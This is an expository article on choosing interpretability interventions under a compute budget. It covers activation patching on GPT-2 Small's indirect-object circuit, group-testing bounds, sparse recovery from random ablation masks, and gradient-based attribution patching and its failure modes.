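# Choosing interventions adaptively under a budget in mechanistic interpretability

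## Interventions, what they measure and what they cost

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Its basic experiment is the *intervention*, in which a researcher changes an internal value while the network processes an input and measures how the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the changed part probably matters for the behaviour under study. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of parts to try, and hundreds of millions of pairs of parts, so researchers often use automated procedures that choose each intervention based on the results of earlier ones. How far researchers can trust such a procedure depends first on what a single intervention measures and how much computation it requires.

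The standard small example is GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as a sequence of *tokens* (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, as a candidate for the next token. A *forward pass* is one complete computation from input tokens to logits. Each input token occupies a *position*. At each position the model keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the *residual stream*, and each of its twelve layers in turn adds its results to that list.

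Each layer contains 12 *attention heads* followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted mix of their contents to the residual stream. The model has 12 layers and therefore 144 heads. "Head 9.6" is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The MLP works on each position separately and has 3,072 *neurons*, each of which computes one number from the residual stream. Heads and neurons have a separate output at every position, so "head 9.6" and "head 9.6 at the last token" are different intervention targets. Researchers call each of these units a *component*, and its value during a forward pass an *activation*.

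### One patch from start to finish

The natural next word after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is Mary, the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task, indirect object identification (IOI), partly because it has a simple solution: output the name that appears only once. Its main measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, presumably in part because the model can prefer Mary to John and still rank "the" or "them" above both.

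*Activation patching* locates the components that carry the information that determines which of two answers the model prefers. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt above and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt that differs in one detail and has a different correct answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component, say head 9.9, with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as normal. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's in all three runs, so it is negative in the corrupted run, and a patch that restores the relevant information raises it.

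TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library built for this kind of work, does this with eight prompts of the same shape. The mean logit difference is 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted ones. (The symmetry is no accident, since the corrupted prompts are the same eight sentences in swapped order.) The tutorial then puts every patch on a common scale, the normalised recovery:

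$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour, and a negative value means it moved the model's behaviour further from the clean behaviour. If patching some head brought the logit difference from −3.55 to −1.42, its recovery would be 2.13/7.10, or 0.30. The tutorial averages over prompts before dividing, which is safer because a single prompt with similar clean and corrupted values could otherwise contribute a very large ratio.

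About ten of the 144 heads stand out. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 help detect the repeated name, heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 move that information to the last position, and head 9.9 copies the right name to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 make the right answer less likely.

A score of 0.5 can be misleading. With clean and corrupted logit differences of plus and minus 3.55, a patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring the logit difference to about zero, and so score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this kind of false positive and advise checking the two logits separately. They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally and is roughly linear in what each component adds to the residual stream.

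Probability is a worse metric than logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched heads one at a time, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in their corrupted runs, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 on probability, short of the cut-off of about −0.027, so it was detected only with logit difference.

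The heads that patching identifies as important depend on how the two prompts differ, as well as on the metric. Patching cannot find components that handle what the prompts share. If only the second John is changed to Mary, the prompts still share everything else, including that the next word should be a name. With this corruption and the logit difference as the metric, Zhang and Nanda detected one of the three "name movers", the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three.

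Patching clean activations into a corrupted run (*denoising*) tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run (*noising*) tests whether the clean activations are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, since components can depend on or substitute for one another.

*Ablation* needs no second prompt of this kind. The researcher runs the clean prompt, replaces a component's output with something neutral, and measures how far the logit difference falls. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which Wang and colleagues consider an arbitrary choice. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to names. Zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output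 over a set of reference prompts, which removes only what varies across the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, because patching changes one chosen detail and tends to keep the network closer to its normal operating range.

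### Where the noise comes from

A trained network is deterministic. The same prompt with the same patch gives the same logits every time, up to rounding in the hardware, so repeating a test on one prompt teaches nothing. But researchers seldom care about one sentence. They want the *effect*, the average change over all the prompts that make up the task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, writes it as an expectation:

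$$\text{effect}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(M_c(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt drawn from the task, *y* is its answer, *M* is the intact model, *M<sub>c</sub>* is the same model under an intervention on *c*, and *L* is the output measure. Sun applies the formula to connections between components, but it also works for heads. Researchers can't run every prompt, so they average over a sample of *n*, and the error depends on which prompts were sampled.

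Across the eight TransformerLens prompts, the unpatched model's logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77. One sentence about Dan and Sid gives 1.72 when Dan is the right answer and 5.28 when Sid is. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes one cause of such gaps: the model gives some names higher logits whatever the context, with John about one logit above Mary, and the bias cancels only if each sentence appears with each name as the right answer. The eight values have a standard deviation of 1.37, so the standard error of their mean is 1.37/√8, or about 0.48. With 200 equally variable prompts it would be about 0.10. This calculation treats the prompts as independent, which mirrored pairs are not quite, and a researcher would have to measure the spread of patching effects separately. Whatever the spread, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

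Replacement values are a second source of randomness. If the corrupted prompt contains randomly drawn names, a different draw gives a different effect. Mean ablation is riskier because the mean is estimated from a sample of reference prompts, and any error in it affects every test in the same way. Averaging over more test prompts does not remove that error.

Repeating a whole search can change the list of components too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for *circuits*, the sets of components or connections thought to carry out a behaviour. They ran it three times under each of five input conditions, on five models. The circuits differed even between repeats of the same condition, but they were largely interchangeable in function, which gives more confidence in the mechanism than in any particular list of components.

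### Counting forward passes

Activation patching takes one forward pass per intervention per prompt. Testing *k* components on *n* prompts takes *n × k* patched passes, plus *n* clean and *n* corrupted passes that the researcher runs once and reuses. The TransformerLens sweep of the heads takes 1,152 patched passes, and a sweep with Zhang and Nanda's 500 prompts takes 72,000. Batching the prompts makes this faster without reducing computation. Extra metrics add almost no computation, since they all use the same logits. A second kind of corruption doubles the number of patched passes.

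Finer-grained questions require many more interventions. The example prompt has 15 tokens, including the marker TransformerLens adds at the start, so treating each of the 144 heads separately at each position gives 2,160 sites.

| Target of each patch | Number of interventions | Patched passes at 200 prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| One head, all positions | 144 | 28,800 |
| One head, one position | 2,160 | 432,000 |
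| Two heads, all positions | 10,296 | 2,059,200 |
| One MLP neuron, all positions | 36,864 | 7,372,800 |
| One MLP neuron, one position | 552,960 | 110,592,000 |

An exhaustive sweep takes more compute in larger models because they have more components and each pass takes more compute. Sun counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters. Testing each connection on 200 prompts would take nearly 16 million passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the compute needed for an exhaustive sweep can be prohibitive in the largest models. Researchers often use gradient estimates instead, which score all sites at once from two forward passes and one backward pass.

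Some of these passes are unnecessary. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical before the second John, and a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Every activation at the first ten positions is therefore the same in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. That leaves five positions, 720 sites and 144,000 passes. Most of these sites probably matter little too, since Wang and colleagues' final circuit of 26 heads covers 1.1% of all head-and-position pairs.

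### Fixed designs and adaptive searches

A *budget* is the number of forward passes, or their equivalent in compute, that a researcher allows for the whole search. A *fixed design* is a list of interventions that the researcher chooses before seeing any results. With a budget of 50,000 forward passes, a fixed design that includes all 720 sites covers 69 prompts.

In an *adaptive search*, the researcher uses earlier results to choose the next intervention. Nanda mentions a simple version, which patches each head at all positions at once and then splits only the important heads by position. On 200 prompts, the sweep of whole heads takes 28,800 passes. Splitting the ten strongest heads over the five remaining positions takes another 10,000, and the clean and corrupted runs bring the total to 39,200, well within the budget. Each estimate now uses 200 prompts instead of 69, which cuts its standard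 error by about 40%. However, the search will miss a head whose effects at two positions cancel out, and it gives no position-by-position results for the other 134 heads.

This design is still adaptive even if the rule is written down in advance. A plan can include "split the ten strongest" before the first forward pass, but which ten heads qualify depends on the data, and might have been different with another sample of prompts. A search can also be adaptive without software. Wang and colleagues worked backwards by hand. They found the name movers by their direct effect on the logits, then looked for heads that influence the name movers, then for heads that feed those. They tested every head at each step, but used the previous result to decide where to measure its influence.

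Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. Exploratory patching usually takes components one at a time, in a sweep, and produces a hypothesis. The 144-head sweep is exploratory even though its design is fixed. Confirmatory patching starts from a stated circuit, intervenes on many components at once, and checks whether performance matches what the hypothesis predicts. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside their circuit, leaving the MLPs alone, and the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This tests *faithfulness*, which is how closely a circuit run on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. For comparison, they built a smaller circuit without the negative heads or the backups. It was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, but further knockouts more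 easily showed that it was incomplete, so faithfulness alone did not identify the better account.

Exploration and confirmation also call for different prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with narrow variations, which help to isolate what each component tracks, and confirming with a wide range of prompts that varies everything named in the hypothesis. The confirmatory test takes far less compute than exploration. Ablating everything outside a circuit counts as a single intervention, so testing 200 fresh prompts takes 200 ablated passes and 200 intact ones, plus the reference runs for the means. Excluding the reference runs, that is about a hundredth of the compute used by the adaptive search above.

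## Deciding what to search for and whether to adapt

"Find the important heads" is too vague to guide a search. It could mean finding the strongest head, every head whose effect exceeds a threshold, or the smallest set of heads that preserves the behaviour. It could also mean getting an accurate average over many interventions. A researcher has to pick a target first, because the target determines which tests are worth running and when to stop.

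### Four targets

A researcher who wants only the strongest head can drop most of the 144 heads almost immediately, because a head that is clearly weaker than the leader needs no more prompts. The search can stop once the leader's confidence interval lies above all the others, provided the intervals account for checking the data repeatedly. Most of the budget goes to heads with effects close to the leader's. Suppose the difference between two heads' effects varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.37, the spread of the logit differences in the TransformerLens tutorial. Separating the heads by two standard errors then takes about 30 prompts if their effects differ by 0.5, and about 750 if they differ by 0.1. Accepting any head within a stated margin of the best is usually sensible.

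A threshold search has to classify every head as above or below the threshold, so it can't drop a head just because it is weaker than the leader. The heads near the threshold now need the most prompts. The search would never finish testing a head whose true effect equals the threshold, so the researcher also needs to set a margin around the threshold within which either classification is acceptable. The threshold should be an absolute number. Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean works for a full sweep, but it depends on the effects of all the heads, and an adaptive search may never measure most of them.

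Finding the smallest sufficient set means testing heads in combination. Researchers usually ablate everything outside a candidate set and check whether faithfulness stays within a tolerance. A natural place to stop is when removing any remaining head would push faithfulness outside the tolerance, though a smaller sufficient set could still exist among the 2<sup>144</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>) possible subsets. Researchers also can't assemble a sufficient set from the heads that do the most damage when ablated. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, identified heads whose removal sharply reduced a model's accuracy at mathematics. When they kept those heads and ablated most of the rest, the model performed poorly.

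A researcher who wants an accurate average, such as a proposed explanation's average error in predicting the results of ablations, doesn't need to single out any component. They write down a rule for drawing test interventions, called the *intervention distribution*, draw from it independently, and stop when the standard error is small enough. A short pilot is enough to estimate the number of draws needed. If they instead choose each intervention based on how the last one turned out, the average no longer describes the stated distribution unless they reweight the results.

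The distribution of interventions can matter a great deal. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing eight "backup" heads, which take over when the name movers fail, lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Erramilli also predicted the effects of 239 partial ablations, and accounting for the interaction between the two groups reduced the mean absolute error only from 0.386 to 0.377. The interaction is large when both groups are removed, but few of the partial ablations come close to removing both.

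### How few yes/no tests could be enough

Suppose 4 of the 1,024 attention heads in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B matter for some behaviour. Testing every head separately takes 1,024 interventions. A *group test* intervenes on many heads at once, and if the behaviour doesn't change, the researcher can rule out the whole group. In *Group Testing* (2019), Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett trace the idea to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the US Army pool soldiers' blood samples when screening for syphilis.

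A counting argument gives the fewest tests that could ever be enough. There are about 45.5 billion ways to choose 4 heads from 1,024. A series of *T* yes/no tests has at most 2<sup>*T*</sup> possible sequences of answers, and a procedure that always succeeds needs a different sequence for each possible set of heads. So

$$T \ge \log_2 \binom{1024}{4} \approx 35.4,$$

which means at least 36 tests. Adapting doesn't get around this limit, since the answers so far determine the next test and there are still only 2<sup>*T*</sup> ways the whole series can go. Falling short is costly too. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) proves that the chance of success shrinks exponentially below the bound. With 30 tests, there are enough answer sequences for only 2.4% of the possible sets.

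| Components | Number that matter | Fewest yes/no tests | Tests one at a time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,024 | 4 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 144 | 4 | 25 | 144 |
| 144 | 10 | 50 | 144 |
| 144 | 26 | 95 | 144 |

The possible saving from adapting depends on how rare the important components are. For GPT-2 Small it is modest, because about ten heads stood out in the TransformerLens sweep and Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads.

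The argument assumes that every test gives the right answer and that a test on a group shows an effect if any member matters. Neither assumption holds exactly for a neural network. An intervention gives a noisy average over prompts, which the researcher has to convert to a yes or no using a cut-off. Effects within a group can also cancel. Using mean ablation, Erramilli found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by about 0.30, while removing the two negative heads raised it by 2.27. Removing all five raised it by only 0.14, so a researcher with a cut-off of 0.2 would discard the whole group, even though all five heads belong to the known circuit.

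If the assumptions do hold, adaptive procedures come close to the limit by splitting the groups that respond. According to *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022), they can find *d* important items among *n* with *d* log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/*d*) tests plus a small multiple of *d*, even when *d* is unknown. For 4 important heads among 1,024, the main term is 32 tests. A fixed design that must never fail needs on the order of *d*² log *n* / log *d* tests (or *n*, if that is smaller), so as *d* grows it comes to need more tests than an adaptive procedure.

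Much of this gap comes from requiring certainty. Aldridge and colleagues focus on fixed designs with a small chance of error, and these can get within a constant factor of the counting bound. A researcher can reduce the number of tests further by looking for only some of the important items. *On Detecting Some Defective Items in Group Testing* (2023) shows that a randomised fixed design can find any ℓ of the *d* items with a number of tests proportional to ℓ log(*n*/*d*), so finding 2 of 10 takes roughly a fifth of the tests needed for all 10.

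Not knowing *d* hurts fixed designs more than adaptive ones. Without any estimate of *d*, a fixed design that uses no randomness needs a number of tests proportional to *n*, which is no real improvement on testing items one at a time. But estimating *d* takes fairly few tests. According to *A tight lower bound on non-adaptive group testing estimation* (2023), the minimum number of tests needed to estimate *d* within a factor of α is on the order of log<sub>α</sub> *n*. For 1,024 heads and a factor of two, that is about 10 tests, ignoring constants.

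### Random subsets and sparse recovery

A yes/no test throws away the size of the response. Another kind of fixed design keeps it. The researcher draws a list of random subsets of components, ablates each subset in turn, records the change in output, and works out the individual effects from all the results together:

$$y = Ax + w$$

Here *y* lists the *m* measured changes and *x* lists the *n* unknown effects. Each row of *A* describes one ablated subset (a *mask*), with a 1 for each component in the subset and a 0 for the rest. If the subset is heads 3.0 and 9.9, the equation models the measured change as the sum of their two effects. The rest of the change goes into *w*, including sampling noise and interactions between components.

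*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses ordinary linear regression to solve this kind of system, which needs at least as many masks as components to give a unique answer. With fewer masks, infinitely many lists of effects fit the data equally well. *Sparse recovery*, also called compressed sensing, chooses among them by assuming that most effects are close to zero. The Lasso, a common method, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute effects, which pushes small effects to exactly zero. If *k* of the *n* components matter and the masks distinguish them well enough, sparse recovery needs about a constant times *k* log(*n*/*k*) masks.

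Bair and colleagues applied the Lasso to the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. For mathematics, they used 100 masks that each zeroed about 20 heads, balanced so that every head appeared in about two masks. They measured accuracy under each mask on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They then ablated the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects and tested the model on the full dataset.

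| Method | Evaluations | Change in GSM8K accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greedy: remove the worst head, sweep again, repeat five times | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| One sweep, take the top five heads | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Random masks | 200 | −39.5 |
| Balanced random masks | 100 | −48.4 |

The balanced design matched a full sweep with a tenth of the evaluations. Its result in this comparison was somewhat lucky, since it averaged −40.6 over three random seeds. Choosing five heads at random gave a drop of about 6 points, so the method certainly did better than chance.

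The method recovered on average a third of the sweep's top five heads with 100 masks, and just over half with 300. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the effect, so the remaining places in the top five go to weak heads that are hard to rank. That seems right, because accuracy on 100 problems has a standard error of around 4 points. Reusing the same problems cancels some of this error, but an effect of a few points is still hard to see in two masks. The method is useful for finding a few heads with large effects, but it is a poor choice for finding every head above a threshold.

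The count of 100 evaluations also seems to leave out the search for mask settings. Bair and colleagues tried several numbers of masks and several mask sizes for each task, then kept the setting whose heads did the most damage when ablated on the same 100 problems. Their suggested starting grid combines 100, 200 and 300 masks with three mask sizes. Running all nine settings separately would take 1,800 evaluations, more than the full sweep. The masks are fixed within each setting, but choosing a setting by its results is an adaptive search.

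### When the effects do not add up

Sparse recovery depends on effects being roughly additive, and Erramilli examines what happens when they are not. In his version the researcher pushes activations by an adjustable amount ε instead of replacing them, and *x* holds the effects of very small pushes. He proves a limit on the unexplained part:

$$|w| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Da\rVert^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu$$

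*L* bounds how sharply the output curves as the activations change, *Da* is the combined shift that mask *a* produces per unit of push, τ is measurement error before dividing by ε, and ν is the remaining sampling error. Larger pushes and masks with a larger combined shift increase the error from curvature, while very small pushes magnify measurement error. The choice of masks therefore changes the size of the error, unlike in a textbook regression. With full ablation, the size of the push is fixed, so the main thing left to control is how many heads each mask removes. Bair and colleagues mostly removed 1% to 5% of heads, because removing too many damaged the model so much that the important heads no longer stood out.

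Erramilli first tested the approach on a small transformer with 32 sites, one for each combination of layer and token position. Patching every site separately showed that four of them held 98.4% of the total squared effect. Sparse recovery needed 12 masks to reproduce these effects with a correlation of 0.989, and it explained 93.5% of the variance on held-out masks. Ridge regression, which does not assume sparsity, needed 32 masks to do as well. By the counting bound, finding 4 items in 32 would take at least 16 masks if each response were only a yes or no. Sparse recovery could use fewer because each response is a number, which carries more information. The 12 masks exclude the extra ones Erramilli used to check the result.

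He then built an artificial system of 64 components in which he planted two individual effects and two effects that depended on pairs. Methods that assumed additivity explained less than half of the variance on new masks, even with 256 measurements. More data could not help, because the fitted equation had no term for a pair. Once he added a column to *A* for each of the 2,016 possible pairs, sparse recovery found the planted pairs and predicted new responses accurately with 64 to 72 masks, depending on the size of the push. The formula *k* log(*n*/*k*) gives about 25 here, so the constant multiplying it was between two and three. Finding the right pairs was also easier than measuring their effects, and it remained possible with four to five times as much noise as accurate prediction could tolerate.

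These savings apply to a system that Erramilli designed to be sparse. If many components or interactions contribute, a small set of masks cannot separate their effects. Poorly chosen masks fail even on a sparse system. For example, if two heads are always ablated together, their columns in *A* are identical, and no analysis can determine which one matters. The fit to the original masks can still look perfect, so Erramilli treats a test on fresh masks as part of the method.

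He also uses fresh masks, ones not used to fit the model, to decide when to stop adding terms. He starts with the additive model and adds interactions only if its error on these masks is above the noise and the larger model reliably reduces that error. On GPT-2 Small, an additive model of name movers, backups and negative heads explained 75% of the variance in new ablations. Adding one term for the interaction between name movers and negative heads raised this to 89%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, he pushed activations along eight directions related to refusing harmful requests. The additive model explained 98.3% of the variance, and adding interactions for all 28 pairs of directions made no detectable difference. He stopped there but noted that his data could not exclude a 5% improvement, the size he had decided in advance would matter.

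Other designs measure interactions from the start. *SPEX* (2025) chooses its masks in advance so that many possible interactions combine into a few known sums, then works out which interaction dominates each sum. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), found that interactions between heads in the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B account for much more of the response in deeper layers. Bair and colleagues did about as well as ProxySPEX with an additive model. Removing their top five heads, found with 300 evaluations, lowered the score by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 for ProxySPEX after 500. The comparison is loose because they searched the whole model and gave ProxySPEX only three layers and a tenth of its original budget. Additive models may well be good enough to find the biggest effects but still be poor at predicting what happens when several heads are removed at once.

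### Lessons from causal discovery

The strongest mathematical case for adapting comes from *causal discovery*, the study of how to work out which variables in a system cause which others. Passive observation can often show that two variables are linked, but not which one influences the other. Intervening on a variable reveals the direction of its links, and it may then be possible to deduce the direction of others.

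*Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) gives the example of 100 variables in a line, with influence spreading outwards from one unknown source. If the source is number 42, intervening on number 50 shows that the source lies to the left. Each further test can halve the remaining stretch, so an adaptive search needs about 7 interventions. A fixed list needs 50, because it must include at least one end of every link in case the source is there. For a line of *n* variables, the number of interventions grows with log *n* for an adaptive search and with *n* for a fixed list.

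Most of the benefit comes from the first chance to adapt. In the line of 100, a researcher can test every tenth variable in one batch and then the nine between two of them in a second, for a total of 19 tests. Choo and Shiragur prove that *r* rounds take *r* × *n*<sup>1/*r*</sup> interventions, up to a constant factor. For 1,024 variables, the formula gives 1,024 interventions with one round, 64 with two, 30 with three and 20 with ten.

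Elrefaey and Pan (2025), in *From Observation to Orientation*, choose each round's interventions by solving an optimisation problem. In simulations, their method recovered the full graph with fewer interventions than random choice did. Random choice is a weak baseline, and a comparison with the best fixed list of interventions would better measure the value of adapting.

Little of the exponential saving carries over to interpretability. Researchers already know a network's wiring. A head in layer 5 can influence one in layer 9 but never the reverse, so the directions that causal discovery finds so efficiently are known before the first test. Researchers don't know how large each effect is. Halving works on the line because a single source determines every direction, so one test gives information about distant variables. No similar structure links the sizes of the heads' effects, so measuring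 head 9.9's effect precisely gives almost no information about the size of head 3.0's.

The theory also assumes that there are no hidden causes, that influences never cancel exactly, and that the data are unlimited. Hidden causes are less of a worry in a network, because all of its activations are available. Cancellation is a real worry, because negative heads work against the name movers. With unlimited data, the effect of every intervention could be measured exactly, but a researcher with a fixed budget of forward passes has to divide it between testing more interventions and using more prompts for each. The result about rounds is probably the most useful one to borrow. Pausing once or twice at well-chosen points to look at the data can be nearly as good as adapting after every test.

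### The case for a fixed list

Fixed designs are easy to run in parallel because all the masks are known in advance, while an adaptive search has to wait for each round to finish before choosing the next masks. With enough hardware, a fixed design that uses three times as many forward passes can still finish first.

A random list of masks also simplifies the statistics. The choice of masks doesn't depend on earlier results, so standard errors have their usual meaning and ordinary regression applies. The data are also easier to reuse if a researcher later wants a different output measure or threshold, because the random list is as informative about the new question as it was about the old one. An adaptive search concentrates its tests on whatever looked important under the original measure.

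For single heads in GPT-2 Small, it usually makes sense to test all 144. This takes 28,800 forward passes at 200 prompts and requires no assumptions about sparsity or additivity. If ten heads matter and the constant from Erramilli's artificial system applies, sparse recovery would need roughly 70 masks, which saves only half the work. Sparse recovery can save far more on the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. If as few as 20 of them accounted for most of the effect, the same calculation gives about 400 masks. A researcher could run those as one fixed batch, then test the strongest candidates individually on new prompts in a second round.

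## Screening with gradients before exact tests

An exact sweep of GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons takes millions of forward passes. *Screening* reduces this number by first estimating every effect with less compute, then running exact tests only on the components with the largest estimates. The most common estimation method is *attribution patching*, which Nanda developed. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without running it.

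### One backward pass for every component

Let *a* be a component's activation in the clean run and *a*′ its activation in the corrupted run, and write *L*(*a*) for the output measure as a function of that one activation. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run changes the measure by *L*(*a*′) − *L*(*a*). If the curve between the two values is nearly straight, its slope at the clean value is enough to predict the change. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

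$$L(a') - L(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and the logit difference rises by 0.4 per unit of activation. The estimated effect of replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one is −1.5 × 0.4, or −0.6. A head in GPT-2 Small outputs 64 numbers at each position, so the researcher multiplies each difference by its own slope and sums the products over all numbers and positions, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

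The two forward passes give every *a* and *a*′, and a backward pass gives the slopes. The backward pass works from the output towards the input, calculating each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it, so a single pass produces a slope for every activation in the network. It takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so one pair of prompts needs the equivalent of about four forward passes, and 200 pairs need about 800. The total is almost the same for 144 heads as for 552,960 combinations of neuron and position. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such combinations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

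The estimates are combined across prompts by averaging their absolute values. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero but a score of 1. This suits a screen, because a component dropped by mistake never gets an exact test, while keeping one by mistake wastes only a single test.

The output measure must also have a nonzero gradient at the clean run. KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones, has a gradient of zero there because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. For this reason, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used task measures such as the logit difference in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

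### From components to connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy's method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), scores connections. An *edge* from head *u* to a later head *v* carries *u*'s output into *v*'s input, and patching it shows *u*'s corrupted output to *v* alone. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if each MLP counts as one component. The estimate for an edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where *z<sub>u</sub>* and *z*′<sub>*u*</sub> are *u*'s clean and corrupted outputs and ∇<sub>*v*</sub>*L* is the slope of the measure with respect to *v*'s input. The first factor depends only on *u* and the second only on *v*, so the same three passes are enough.

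On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching and found an *R*² of only 0.27, with estimated effects about twice as large as the true ones. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP did better than ACDC, a search that removes edges one at a time using exact patches, at recovering the circuits that human researchers had found. A screen can work despite inaccurate estimates because it only has to rank the important edges near the top. The outliers that Syed and colleagues examined were overestimates, which an exact test would reveal.

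### When the slope misleads

Underestimates are the main danger, and the attention softmax often causes them. A head scores each position by comparing a *query* at the current position with that position's *key*, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes a single key, the weight on that position is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* is its score relative to the other positions. This curve is almost flat when *s* is large, so a gradient taken there can underestimate the patch's effect.

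Suppose *s* is 8 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and the logit difference is 3 times the attention weight. The patch lowers the weight from 0.9997 to 0.1192, so the true effect is −2.64. But the slope of the logit difference with respect to *s* is only 0.001 at the clean value. Multiplying it by the change of −10 gives an estimated effect of −0.01, so a gradient screen would place this key among the components with no effect.

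| Method | Effect in this example |
|---|---:|
| Exact patch | −2.64 |
| Slope at the clean value | −0.01 |
| Average of five slopes | −2.25 |
| Softmax recalculated exactly | −2.64 |

The average of five slopes is the idea behind EAP with *integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced. They blend the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) of the two prompts in several proportions, calculate the slopes for each blend, and average them:

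$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. With *m* = 5, their usual choice, the scores in the example are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 if *s* changes in proportion to the blend. The slopes at 0 and 2 are large enough to reveal the effect. The blends also make KL divergence usable, since its slope is no longer zero everywhere. Each pair of prompts takes about as much compute as 16 forward passes instead of four.

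Averaging a component's gradients along the line between its two activations would give its exact effect with enough steps, but each component would need separate runs. EAP-IG instead blends the whole input so that all edges can share the same five runs, which means more steps are no longer guaranteed to give the exact effect. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits based on exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

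Kramár and colleagues address the softmax problem directly with AtP*, which makes two corrections to attribution patching. The first recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then uses the slope only for the computation after the softmax. In the example, the weight changes by −0.88 and the slope with respect to the weight is 3, which gives −2.64. This matches the true effect exactly only because the rest of the example is linear. The correction takes less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. It applies only when the patch target is a query or key, so it leaves the scores of the 144 head outputs unchanged, even though those outputs can affect saturated attention in later layers.

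The second correction deals with cancellation. A patch can change the logits directly and also change what later layers compute. Suppose the direct route lowers the logit difference by 2.00 and a later layer raises it by 1.80, so the true effect is −0.20. If the linear approximation overestimates the later layer's contribution by 11%, the estimate is −2.000 + 1.998 = −0.002. This is a hundredth of the true value, because the error of 0.198 is almost as large as the net effect.

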